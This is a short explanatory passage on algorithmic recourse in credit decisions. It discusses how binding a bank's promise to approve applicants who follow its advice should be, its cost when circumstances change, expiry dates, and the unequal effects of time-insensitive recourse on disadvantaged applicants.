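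The promise is less useful to an applicant whose circumstances change. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe a borrower who saves the agreed amount but whose working hours are cut in the meantime, so the new assessment predicts a default. Lending anyway could cost the bank money and bankrupt the borrower, while refusing would waste the borrower's effort and destroy their trust. They therefore prefer to build the margin into the advice from the start.

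Guaranteeing a loan to applicants who follow the bank's advice also doesn't make them more likely to repay it. If the advice doesn't either, König and colleagues call the guarantee a binding commitment to misclassification, because the bank has to approve people it expects to default. If following the advice does make people more likely to repay, the guarantee costs the bank much less, since any accurate model would probably accept them anyway.

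König and colleagues say that advice should either remain valid indefinitely or have a clear expiry date. An expiry date limits the bank's risk, but it has to allow for how long the action takes. Beretta warns that recourse methods that ignore time can deepen inequality for disadvantaged groups. For example, a six-month promise is of little use to an applicant who needs a year to save $5,000, even if a better-paid applicant could save it in time.
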